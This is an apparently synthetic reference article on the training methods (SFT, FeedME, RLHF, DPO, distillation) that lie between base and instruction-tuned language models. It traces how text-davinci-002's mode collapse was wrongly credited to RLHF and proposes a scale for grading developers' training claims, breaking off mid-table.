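# Reliability of reported training methods in comparisons of base and instruction-tuned language models

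## How a base model becomes an instruction-tuned model

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers often release one in two versions. The base model has learned from a very large collection of documents and continues whatever text it receives. The instruction-tuned model starts from the base model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and is trained further to answer requests. All training after the base model is called post-training.

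Developers usually turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model through a series of post-training stages that use different data and training methods, and they have changed this series a good deal since 2022. But researchers who compare the two models to learn how post-training affects accuracy, tone or variety often attribute the differences to a single method, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

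### Next-token prediction and entropy

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model produces a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from that base, gives the name and the years in office, then stops.

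Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_i$ it equals

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. Suppose that only four tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 25%, the entropy is 2 bits, the same as for two tosses of a fair coin. If one token has 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. Mode collapse is the name for a model whose outputs concentrate on a few answers or patterns.

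Temperature also affects the spread, but it is a sampling setting and does not change the weights. The sampling software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. At temperature 2, the 97/1/1/1 split becomes roughly 77/8/8/8, and its entropy rises to about 1.15 bits.

### Pretraining and midtraining

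Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that, given existing text, the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The text comes from outside the model, but people did not necessarily write it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in its pretraining data.

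Midtraining continues with the same objective on a smaller, more carefully selected mix of data. For Olmo 3, it covers 100 billion tokens, and the developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Midtraining for the largest K2-Horizon model used about 1.9 trillion tokens. That mix included instruction-following data and records of agents at work. The agent records were already in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that wrap user and assistant turns. A model labeled "base" can therefore have already been trained on many instructions with their answers.

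### Supervised fine-tuning and selected samples

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective from pretraining but trains the model on example requests paired with answers. Usually only the answer tokens count towards the loss (Lambert, *Lecture 2*), so the model learns to write answers rather than requests.

The answers in SFT data normally come from people or other models. In 2022, about ten thousand good examples written by people could produce a leading model. Most answers now come from models, and Lambert puts the SFT data at about 300 million tokens for Tülu 3 and about 20 billion for the Olmo 3 reasoning model a year later. Developers may also use models related to the one they are training. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi used its own specialised checkpoints (saved sets of weights) to generate the SFT answers for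 MiMo-V2-Flash.

Rejection sampling trains a model on its own best answers. The current model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0, a scoring model rates them, and developers run ordinary SFT on the best. OpenAI used a similar method, FeedME, for text-davinci-002, whose training is often misdescribed. FeedME is SFT on human demonstrations and on model samples that labellers gave the top rating. In both methods, human judgement determines, directly or through the scoring model, which answers enter the training set. The model still learns by imitation. Low-rated answers are left out of the data, so the loss doesn't push the model away from them.

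### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard description of RLHF for instruction following comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. Their starting point was that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. They proceeded in three steps, with a team of about 40 contractors as labellers:

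1. Labellers wrote demonstrations, and the team ran SFT on GPT-3 with them (about 13,000 prompts).
2. Labellers ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings (33,000 prompts).
3. The SFT model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the weights to raise the score.

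The reward model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training fits these scores to labellers' preferences, modelling the probability that a labeller prefers one answer to another as the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. An answer that scores one point higher therefore has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. Most of the ranked answers in the InstructGPT data came from the SFT models and some from models already trained with PPO, so the preference data compared outputs from the developer's own models.

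The third step maximises the following objective, in the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $D$ is the collection of prompts, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over answers sampled from $\pi$. The first term rewards answers with high scores. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient $\beta$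 sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate and to preserve diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. They show that the best model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer gets 88% of their combined probability with $\beta = 0.5$ and practically all of it with $\beta = 0.1$. Real training only approximates this solution, but two developers can both truthfully report using RLHF and still obtain models of very different entropy because they chose different values of $\beta$.

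Even InstructGPT did not keep its training stages fully separate. The full method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) adds a term to the objective that trains the model to keep predicting pretraining text, because PPO alone had lowered scores on public benchmarks. The team also chose its SFT checkpoint by reward-model score, so some information about preferences reached the SFT model before reinforcement learning began.

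### The narrow and the loose sense of "RLHF"

In the narrow sense, RLHF is the third step, which optimises a model's own outputs against a reward model fitted to human preferences. Many authors use the term more loosely, for any training on preference data or even for post-training as a whole. Lambert, for instance, writes of early "post-trained (or RLHF-tuned)" models, and notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI systems.

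Using "RLHF" loosely is convenient in a lecture but causes trouble in a comparison, where the name of the method is supposed to explain the result. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the recipe of Llama 3, which used a reward model only to filter samples and included no online reinforcement learning. Llama 3 is therefore an RLHF model only in the loose sense, and the objective above cannot explain its behaviour. The term "RLHF" is best kept for the narrow sense when it appears without a qualifier.

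### Direct preference optimisation and verifiable rewards

Rafailov and colleagues devised direct preference optimisation (DPO) as a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They rearranged the exact solution so that the reward appears as a ratio between the model and its reference, and substituted that ratio into the preference formula. The score that this implies for an answer $y$ is

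$$s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

and for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Unlike rejection sampling, DPO does learn from the rejected answers.

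DPO trains on a fixed dataset of answer pairs. In the original outline, the reference model writes both answers and people label them, but Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public preference data, whose answers may come from quite different models. In either case, the model does not write new answers during training. Although RLHF and DPO share an objective in theory, they can expose the model to different text.

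Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards again trains the model on its own newly generated output, but uses a program instead of a reward model. For a mathematical problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. The reward includes no human preferences, so readers cannot tell from the statement that a developer "used RL" whether human preferences shaped the result. There are also mixed forms. For qualities such as helpfulness, the MiMo-V2-Flash developers had a language model grade answers against written rubrics, rather than using a program's check or a reward model fitted to human rankings.

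### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs or probabilities of another model, the teacher. In offline distillation, the teacher generates text and the student learns to imitate it. This overlaps with SFT, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes SFT on teacher-written reasoning as a kind of distillation. A model card that mentions only SFT may therefore describe a model whose style and habits come largely from another developer's model.

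In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the reason to prefer this method is that it reduces the mismatch between the text a student sees in training and the text it later produces.

### Recipes from 2022 to 2026

The table follows the survey by Lambert and Timbers, except for its last row, which comes from *K2-Horizon*.

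| Model | Year | Post-training, in order |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | SFT, then several rounds of rejection sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | 2024 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on selected samples, more reinforcement learning |
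| MiMo-V2-Flash | 2026 | SFT, specialist teachers, on-policy distillation into one model |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | Five reinforcement-learning specialists, merging of their weights, SFT |

Specialists became common because mathematics, coding and agent tasks began to compete when developers trained them in one run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the solution on a large scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. More than ten of these experts then served as teachers for one student, which minimised

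$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ the $i$-th expert and $w_i$ its weight. The KL divergence that acts as a brake in RLHF is here the quantity to minimise. DeepSeek replaced its earlier mixed reinforcement-learning stage entirely with this step. It also gave up conventional scalar reward models, the kind that RLHF in the narrow sense relies on, and had the model itself judge answers to tasks that are hard to verify.

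Developers who report the same technique still apply it differently, in ways that matter for attribution. MiMo-V2-Flash by default combines the teachers' signal with other rewards in the final stage. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists and no such rewards in that stage. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve teachers and an objective consisting only of the divergence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only two experts, one for agent tasks and one for alignment. Although no verifier reward entered the last stage of Motif 3, reinforcement learning still shaped the model because it shaped the teachers.

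A training recipe may not apply to every model in a family. The 3.7B and 7B K2-Horizon models received an extra round of preference optimisation after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using pairs mined from their own repetitive loops. The 0.9B model skipped the final SFT and learned from several teacher models by distillation. Lambert and Timbers list GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 among the 2026 models that do not use multi-teacher distillation.

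### What a comparison of the two versions asks

A comparison of a base model with its instruction-tuned version is meant to show what the training between the two checkpoints changed. InstructGPT's developers could attribute parts of the change to separate training stages because they had every intermediate model. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, the figure fell to 71%, so part of the apparent gain was available without further training. SFT and PPO each accounted for another part.

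An outside researcher often has only the first and last checkpoints, and so can measure only the combined effect of the training stages between them. If the tuned model has much lower entropy than the base model, the cause could be SFT on uniform answers from a single teacher, RLHF with a small $\beta$, or on-policy distillation. The Solar Open 2 developers note that their distillation objective concentrates the student on continuations in which the teacher has high confidence. The entropy measurement would look much the same in each case, so the researcher needs to know how the model was actually trained to identify the cause and judge whether the finding should carry over to another developer's model.

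## A behaviour credited to the wrong training method: text-davinci-002

For much of 2022, many researchers believed that OpenAI had used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model available through its API. The model's answers varied far less than a base model's, and RLHF seemed to explain why. OpenAI had in fact used FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This correction invalidated several conclusions drawn from the model's behaviour, though most of the observations themselves still held.

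### What OpenAI published in early 2022

OpenAI announced its instruction-following models on 27 January 2022 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. The main text calls RLHF the company's core technique, describes the reward model and PPO, and presents the resulting InstructGPT models as the new default on the API. But according to a footnote, the deployed models are updated versions that OpenAI trained on the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different" method, which it promised to describe in a forthcoming publication.

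The name InstructGPT therefore covered two sets of models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, it means the models that OpenAI trained with PPO and an added pretraining term. On the API, it meant text-davinci-001 and its successor, text-davinci-002. Someone who knew the paper but missed the footnote would assume that the two sets were the same. Readers who saw the footnote still could not tell from it whether OpenAI had adjusted a setting or dropped reinforcement learning.

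### janus's observations

The pseudonymous researcher janus described the model's behaviour at length in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (8 November 2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture. The original title ended with "due to RLHF".

janus began with an odd question, "Are bugs real?", and sampled several answers at temperature 1. The continuations from davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, went in many directions. Text-davinci-002 produced nearly the same answer each time, to the effect that the question has no single answer, and often gave the next token a probability above 99%. "Are AIs real?" led to almost the same wording.

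At first janus suspected overfitting. The training data might have contained many evasive answers to controversial questions, and the model might have treated the question about bugs as one of them. A second example made this explanation less convincing. janus asked for a story in the style of an anonymous message board, told by a lawyer whom a Google engineer had hired to represent a chatbot. In one completion after another, the narrator left soon after the story began. OpenAI's training data was unlikely to contain many stories of that kind, so janus concluded that the narrowing had spread beyond the types of request used in training.

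In the best-known test, a prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other prompts, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. Putting 70% on one number and dividing the rest evenly among the other hundred would give an entropy of about 2.9 bits, compared with 6.7 bits for a uniform choice.

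People are also poor at choosing numbers at random, so a model that imitates a person's answer need not produce a uniform distribution. janus tried prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die instead of choosing a number, and text-davinci-002 still favoured one result, usually the highest. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, text-davinci-002 gave a flatter distribution than davinci. Much of that difference disappeared when janus placed the same code inside a chat, so how widely the model spread its probability depended on the format of the prompt.

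#### Higher temperature and edited answers

Some readers suggested that the training had merely acted like a lower sampling temperature. If so, raising the temperature should have restored the variety. janus found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference to the answers about bugs. At 1.9 the answers soon broke down into nonsense, but they stayed close to the usual answer until the model sampled an unsuitable token.

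A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that one token has a probability of 99.9% and ten thousand unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At temperature 1.4, the favoured token still has about 91%. At 1.9, it has about 33%, and the unsuitable tokens share the rest. A few sensible alternatives with very low probabilities would gain little compared with the unsuitable tokens, because raising the temperature does not selectively favour continuations that a reader would find reasonable.

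janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. In one answer, janus changed a sentence so that some people believed in bugs because they naively mistook shadows for substance. The model continued in keeping with the edit for a while, then closed with exactly the same final sentence as before: it is up to the individual to decide. Several smaller edits led back to much the same ending, though one of the later ones did not. janus called such endings attractors and had found none like them in the base model, even at low temperature.

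These demonstrations used selected prompts and did not estimate how often the behaviour occurred. janus listed exceptions, including prompts on which text-davinci-002 gave varied answers. Questions and instructions were the most likely to cause collapse, while a few varied examples in the prompt could prevent it. The evidence is enough to establish that text-davinci-002 and davinci behaved very differently on some prompts, but not to identify the cause.

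### The correction and how the assumption spread

Later in November, janus added a correction to the top of the post and also published the correction separately as *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. Several credible sources had provided evidence that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. janus removed "due to RLHF" from the title, left the rest of the text unchanged, and asked readers to replace "RLHF" with "mystery method" wherever it referred to this model's training.

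janus could not remember how the assumption had become an established fact. For months janus had discussed odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and nobody had objected. Some of them seemed likely to know how OpenAI trained its models, so janus may have taken their silence as confirmation. Other posts and articles made the same assumption. janus apologised for helping to spread it, and found OpenAI's footnote only on the day of the correction, some ten months after the announcement.

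The behaviour had also made the assumption more convincing. Pretraining rewards a model for matching the spread of its data, and janus thought that such extreme confidence in one arbitrary outcome looked more like a result of reinforcement learning. A reward model scores each answer separately, so a model gains nothing by varying its answers to the same question. But SFT on uniform answers can also narrow a model's outputs, so no one could tell from the behaviour alone which method OpenAI had used.

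After the correction, janus still had evidence that RLHF could cause mode collapse, from two models that OpenAI had optimised too strongly against a reward model. One wrote summaries to a fixed template, with the same spelling mistakes each time. The other was rewarded for positive sentiment and steered every story towards a wedding party, though janus knew of it only from an account by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. janus concluded that some method other than RLHF could also produce mode collapse.

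### OpenAI's model index

OpenAI then named the method, FeedME, on a web page called "Model index for researchers". Under this method, a model's answer could enter the training data only if labellers rated it 7 out of 7 for overall quality. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same classification and expands FeedME as "Feedback Made Easy".

| Model | Starting point | Method |
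|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Further training on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | Described as an improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with reward models |

The index also identified the base of text-davinci-002 as code-davinci-002, a model trained on billions of lines of source code as well as ordinary text. Many comparisons had treated davinci as the base, so the differences they found included the effects of this additional training.

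Scale AI, a data-labelling company, drew the same distinction when text-davinci-003 came out. Its article *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls the new model a "true" RLHF model and its predecessor a supervised fine-tuned one. The article shortens the predecessor's name to "davinci-002", which OpenAI later used for a different model. According to OpenAI's *davinci-002*, the later model is a replacement for the GPT-3 base models and was not trained to follow instructions. Anyone who looks up "davinci-002" today can easily mistake this base model for the FeedME model.

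OpenAI eventually took the index down, but an archived copy survives, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) reproduces its entries in an appendix. These copies show what OpenAI stated but add no independent evidence that the statement was complete. OpenAI also warned in the index that models with the same training method might have been trained on different data, because it generally used the best datasets available at the time.

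### The 2023 replication

Once text-davinci-003 was available, researchers could test a model that OpenAI said it had trained with PPO. Conjecture published one such test in March 2023, in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. On janus's first random-number prompt, text-davinci-002 again collapsed on 97, but text-davinci-003 did not. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the team found that the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy.

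The first version of this comparison wrongly used davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. In a footnote to the Conjecture post, janus had already named code-davinci-002 as the more likely base and reported that its random numbers were typically very similar to davinci's. janus's contrast on random numbers therefore held up with the correct base.

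The replication gave somewhat weaker evidence than the original comparison. With davinci, the team had found a prompt on which the base model had by far the lowest entropy of the three models, but they had no such clear case with code-davinci-002. On the prompt they used to show low entropy in the base model, text-davinci-002 also seemed not to answer with a number in the requested range, which made its result hard to compare. The API did not return probabilities for every token, so the team could only calculate how high the entropy might be if the missing probability was evenly spread.

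They also reran the lawyer story using davinci at temperature 0.3. The narrator left in six of ten continuations, and three others fell into repetition. The team took this as a warning against judging an ending unlikely from one model's outputs. The result is weak evidence about the correct base model because it came from davinci. The low temperature also made repeated endings more likely.

#### The argument from the KL penalty

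*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* also offers a theoretical reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from SFT. SFT usually lacks the KL penalty used in RLHF. If the penalty keeps a model's distribution close to that of its reference model, the two models' entropies should also stay close. The team conceded that the bound on the difference in entropy might be too loose to matter in practice.

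The post also describes the penalty's reference model as the base model, but in the InstructGPT method it is the SFT model. If SFT has already narrowed the answers, the penalty keeps the model close to that narrowed version.

The strength of the penalty matters as well. Suppose that the reference model chooses uniformly among the 101 integers from 0 to 100. The best model's probabilities are then proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ as the penalty coefficient. For 97 to reach 70%, it must be about 233 times as likely as each other number, so its reward must be higher by

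$$\beta \ln(0.70/0.003) \approx 5.45\,\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.55 points is enough to produce a strong collapse despite the KL penalty. In a reward model fitted to preferences, that advantage corresponds to a modest preference, with labellers choosing 97 over another number about 63% of the time. It is not known whether text-davinci-003 avoided 97 because of its KL penalty, its data or something else.

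### Gwern's objection to token entropy

The writer Gwern Branwen objected in the comments that the replication had measured the wrong thing. A model can have many plausible next tokens at each step and still produce texts that all mean the same thing. Gwern compared this with a chess grandmaster who has several good moves against a weak opponent and wins whichever one he plays. Every story from the wedding-party model could likewise end at a wedding even if its next-token entropy were ordinary.

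Gwern's experience suggested the opposite of what the replication found. Text-davinci-003 wrote narrow, sentimental verse and was hard to steer away from it, while text-davinci-002 changed topics and forms easily. Gwern ranked davinci as the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 as the least. This showed only that a user could more easily prompt text-davinci-002 to write something else, not that it had avoided collapse. Gwern proposed measuring entropy over longer passages or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

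The replication's author said the post was not meant to deny mode collapse, and agreed that the phenomenon was hard to measure. The author had already tried OpenAI's embeddings, but stopped because they placed similar completions far apart. The author and Gwern also disagreed about whether RLHF needs special measures to prevent collapse. The author cited an Anthropic paper suggesting that the KL penalty might be unnecessary. Gwern answered that OpenAI had mixed pretraining data into its RLHF training, which works much like a penalty, and the author accepted that this choice probably mattered.

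Gwern's ranking rests on informal use, including one evening of Japanese verse, and nobody in the exchange tested it systematically. The criticism of the measurement is still sound, because entropy at a single token suits a question whose answer is one number, while poems and stories need measures of diversity over whole texts. The failure to reproduce 97 is good evidence against the specific claim that RLHF makes models favour that number, but much weaker evidence about RLHF's effect on variety in general.

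### Why the FeedME label did not settle the cause

FeedME's training data included samples generated by other models. A reader of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, which models these were. Leike answered that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", and that probably very few came from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those earlier models, so they could have been RLHF models, models tuned only on human demonstrations, or earlier FeedME models.

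If the samples came from RLHF models, text-davinci-002 might have learned the collapse by imitating them. RLHF would then be an indirect cause, even though the last stage of training was SFT. The March 2023 team thought this unlikely because text-davinci-003 had not collapsed on 97, so RLHF samples presumably did not show the pattern. But text-davinci-003 came out after text-davinci-002 and could not have been the source of its training samples. Its behaviour on a few prompts is weak evidence about the unnamed models that produced them.

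Selecting samples could also have narrowed the outputs without any RLHF. Suppose an earlier model gives an evasive answer half the time, and labellers give the top rating to 60% of evasive answers and 20% of direct ones. Evasive answers then make up 75% of the selected samples. If a new model learns that proportion and developers repeat the process, the share rises to 90%. Labellers rate each sample separately, so they have no reason to mark down an evasive answer for resembling the others.

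Researchers have also disagreed about whether FeedME counts as reinforcement learning. Some argue that it does in a broad sense, because repeatedly sampling answers, rating them and training on the best pushes a model towards high reward. Others object that the model only imitates successful examples. This disagreement is about terminology, and the origin of the samples remains unknown either way. OpenAI began withdrawing access to code-davinci-002 in March 2023, which removed the correct base model from further tests. One commenter had already proposed a cleaner experiment, in which researchers train several models themselves with different methods on known data.

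### The claim in later papers

The original attribution persisted after the correction. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (February 2023) describes mode collapse in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning as "pretty well-understood" and cites janus's post. The citation has some basis, because the post includes the template summaries and the wedding parties, but most of the post's experiments concern a model that OpenAI had not trained with RLHF.

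Text-davinci-002 should not be counted as evidence that RLHF can reduce the variety of a model's outputs, but considerable other evidence supports that claim. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of a model's samples. It also cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF had harmed GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The March 2023 team also acknowledged the GPT-4 result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews later reports of repetitive or narrow responses after RLHF, and of similar effects after other kinds of preference-based fine-tuning.

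Readers can draw too strong a conclusion from a comparison even when the training methods are labelled correctly. Liu and colleagues had people rank summaries written to specific instructions and converted the ranks to scores from 1 to 5. Text-davinci-002 scored 2.34 and text-davinci-003 scored 3.24. The paper correctly describes the first model as supervised and the second as trained with RLHF. But OpenAI might also have changed the training data between the two, so the 0.9-point gap does not measure what PPO added.

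### The dispute over OpenAI's candour

In February 2025 the question came up again on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, under the title "OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF". A user accused OpenAI of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, from the announcement in January 2022 until it published its model index, which the user dated to October. The user said almost everyone had believed that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, and challenged others to name one person who had understood correctly during those months. The user did not count later clarifications by OpenAI staff, because they came after the index, and was less certain about the company's conduct from then on.

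Another participant replied that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper, but that people who did not read the documentation very carefully could easily conclude it was. The participant agreed that OpenAI as an organisation had done little to clear up the confusion, though individual researchers had done more.

The charge of lying is hard to sustain because OpenAI disclosed in the footnote that the deployed models were trained with a different method. But the disclosure was poor, since the main text presents reinforcement learning as the core technique and "slightly different" is a misleading description of a method that omits it. The fact that nearly everyone misunderstood the announcement is much stronger evidence of its effect on readers than of OpenAI's intent. The length of OpenAI's silence is also uncertain, because a reader of janus's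 November correction described the index as having just appeared, which suggests a date somewhat later than October.

### What the correction changed

| What researchers believed | What was true | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. | OpenAI reported FeedME, a form of SFT. | janus's observations stand, but they are not direct evidence about RLHF. |
| The InstructGPT models on the API were those in the paper. | The paper's models used PPO; text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 used FeedME. | Results from the paper do not automatically apply to the API models. |
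| davinci was the base of text-davinci-002. | The base was code-davinci-002. | The replication lost its clearest case of a low-entropy base model. janus's random-number contrast held. |
| RLHF caused the preference for 97. | text-davinci-003, trained with PPO, did not show it on the same prompt. | That specific claim failed. Other evidence still links RLHF to reduced variety. |
| The FeedME label ruled out any role for RLHF. | Earlier tuned models, whose training OpenAI did not disclose, wrote most of the samples. | The cause of the collapse in text-davinci-002 remains unknown. |

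## Reading and grading what developers say about training

Researchers misjudged text-davinci-002 because they relied on a paper about other OpenAI models. The same mistake is still easy to make because information about a model's training is often scattered across a technical report, a model card (a short description released with the model) and later corrections, and these may disagree.

### Finding the record for one checkpoint

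The search begins with the model's full identifier, because a name such as "Llama 3.1" covers several sizes, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and others publish compressed or further-trained copies under similar names. For a downloadable model, the researcher should note the repository and revision, because a developer can replace the files without changing the name. For a model behind an API, the dated version matters more than the short alias, which may later point to a newer model.

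Published comparisons do not always make clear which model they tested. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compares the writing style of 17 models and lists one of them as OLMo-1B-Instruct in the results but as OLMo-2-Instruct in a figure caption. OLMo and OLMo 2 are successive generations from the Allen Institute for AI with separate training records, so a reader cannot tell which record applies.

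The next step is to identify the parent, the model from which training started. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* names the gpt-oss models as the parents of the company's two content-labelling models. The gpt-oss models can already answer requests and reason, so comparing parent and child would measure only the effect of the latest round of training, which is much less than the full difference from a base model.

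Once researchers have both names, they can look for the exact checkpoint in the technical report, including its footnotes and appendices, and then in the model card and release announcement. Documents about later models can also help, because developers sometimes use them to correct what they said about earlier ones. It is sensible to save copies, since developers may delete pages, as OpenAI did with its model index.

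Notes should keep the developer's own wording. "Fine-tuning" can mean updating all of a model's weights, updating some layers while freezing others, or training small added modules called adapters (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026, *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*). A researcher who records "fine-tuned" as "SFT" adds an assumption to the developer's statement.

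### A scale for the evidence

The five grades below are this reference's own proposal and not an established standard.

| Grade | What is available | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Data, code and checkpoints for every stage | Olmo 3 | Outsiders can inspect each stage and measure the model before and after it. |
| B | A technical report that names the method for that checkpoint | MiMo-V2-Flash | A statement about the method, on the developer's word |
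| C | A model card that describes the family | Llama 3.1 | A broad statement, for instance that preference data played some part |
| D | A staff member's remark | Jan Leike's reply about the FeedME samples | A qualified statement, and a lead to follow up |
| E | Only the absence of any contradiction | The belief in 2022 that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model | No statement about the method |

The order reflects how specific a record is and how easily outsiders can check it, not how likely it is to be true. An engineer who worked on a training run may know more about it than whoever wrote the model card, but remarks are informal, rely on memory and often don't make clear which checkpoint they describe. A first-hand remark that contradicts a card is a reason to trust the card less and look for more evidence.

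Each claim gets its own grade, so one model can have several. OpenAI, for example, names the exact parent models of gpt-oss-safeguard but describes the training only as post-training. A conclusion that depends on several facts can be graded no higher than the worst documented one. Suppose a researcher attributes a tuned model's narrow style to DPO with answers from a particular teacher. If the developer's report names DPO (grade B) but the teacher's identity is a guess that nobody has disputed (grade E), the conclusion gets an E.

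A statement that a developer repeats word for word in a second document still counts as one source. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* and *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* contain the same sentence about post-training data, which lists instructions paired with responses, human preference data and tool-use data. The sentence establishes that Google used human preferences in training but not how, since developers can use preference data to fit a reward model, run DPO or filter samples. For Deep Think, Google adds that it used "novel reinforcement learning techniques" suited to multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but does not specify there whether a program, a reward model or another language model scored the answers.

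### Two labels for Llama 3.1

Meta states in the Llama 3.1 model card that the tuned versions use SFT and RLHF. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the same models, instead describes repeated rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO.

The card is right only if "RLHF" is used loosely, because Meta used its reward model only to filter samples. The paper describes the procedure step by step, so it should take precedence over a single word in the card.

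Mahapatra's comparison of four pairs of base and tuned models shows the risk of relying on the label. The study counts 24 features of style, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each model, and divides each feature's frequency by its frequency in human text. Mahapatra treats the two Llama pairs as "additionally RLHF-tuned" and uses them to separate the effect of RLHF from that of instruction tuning.

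| Pair | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
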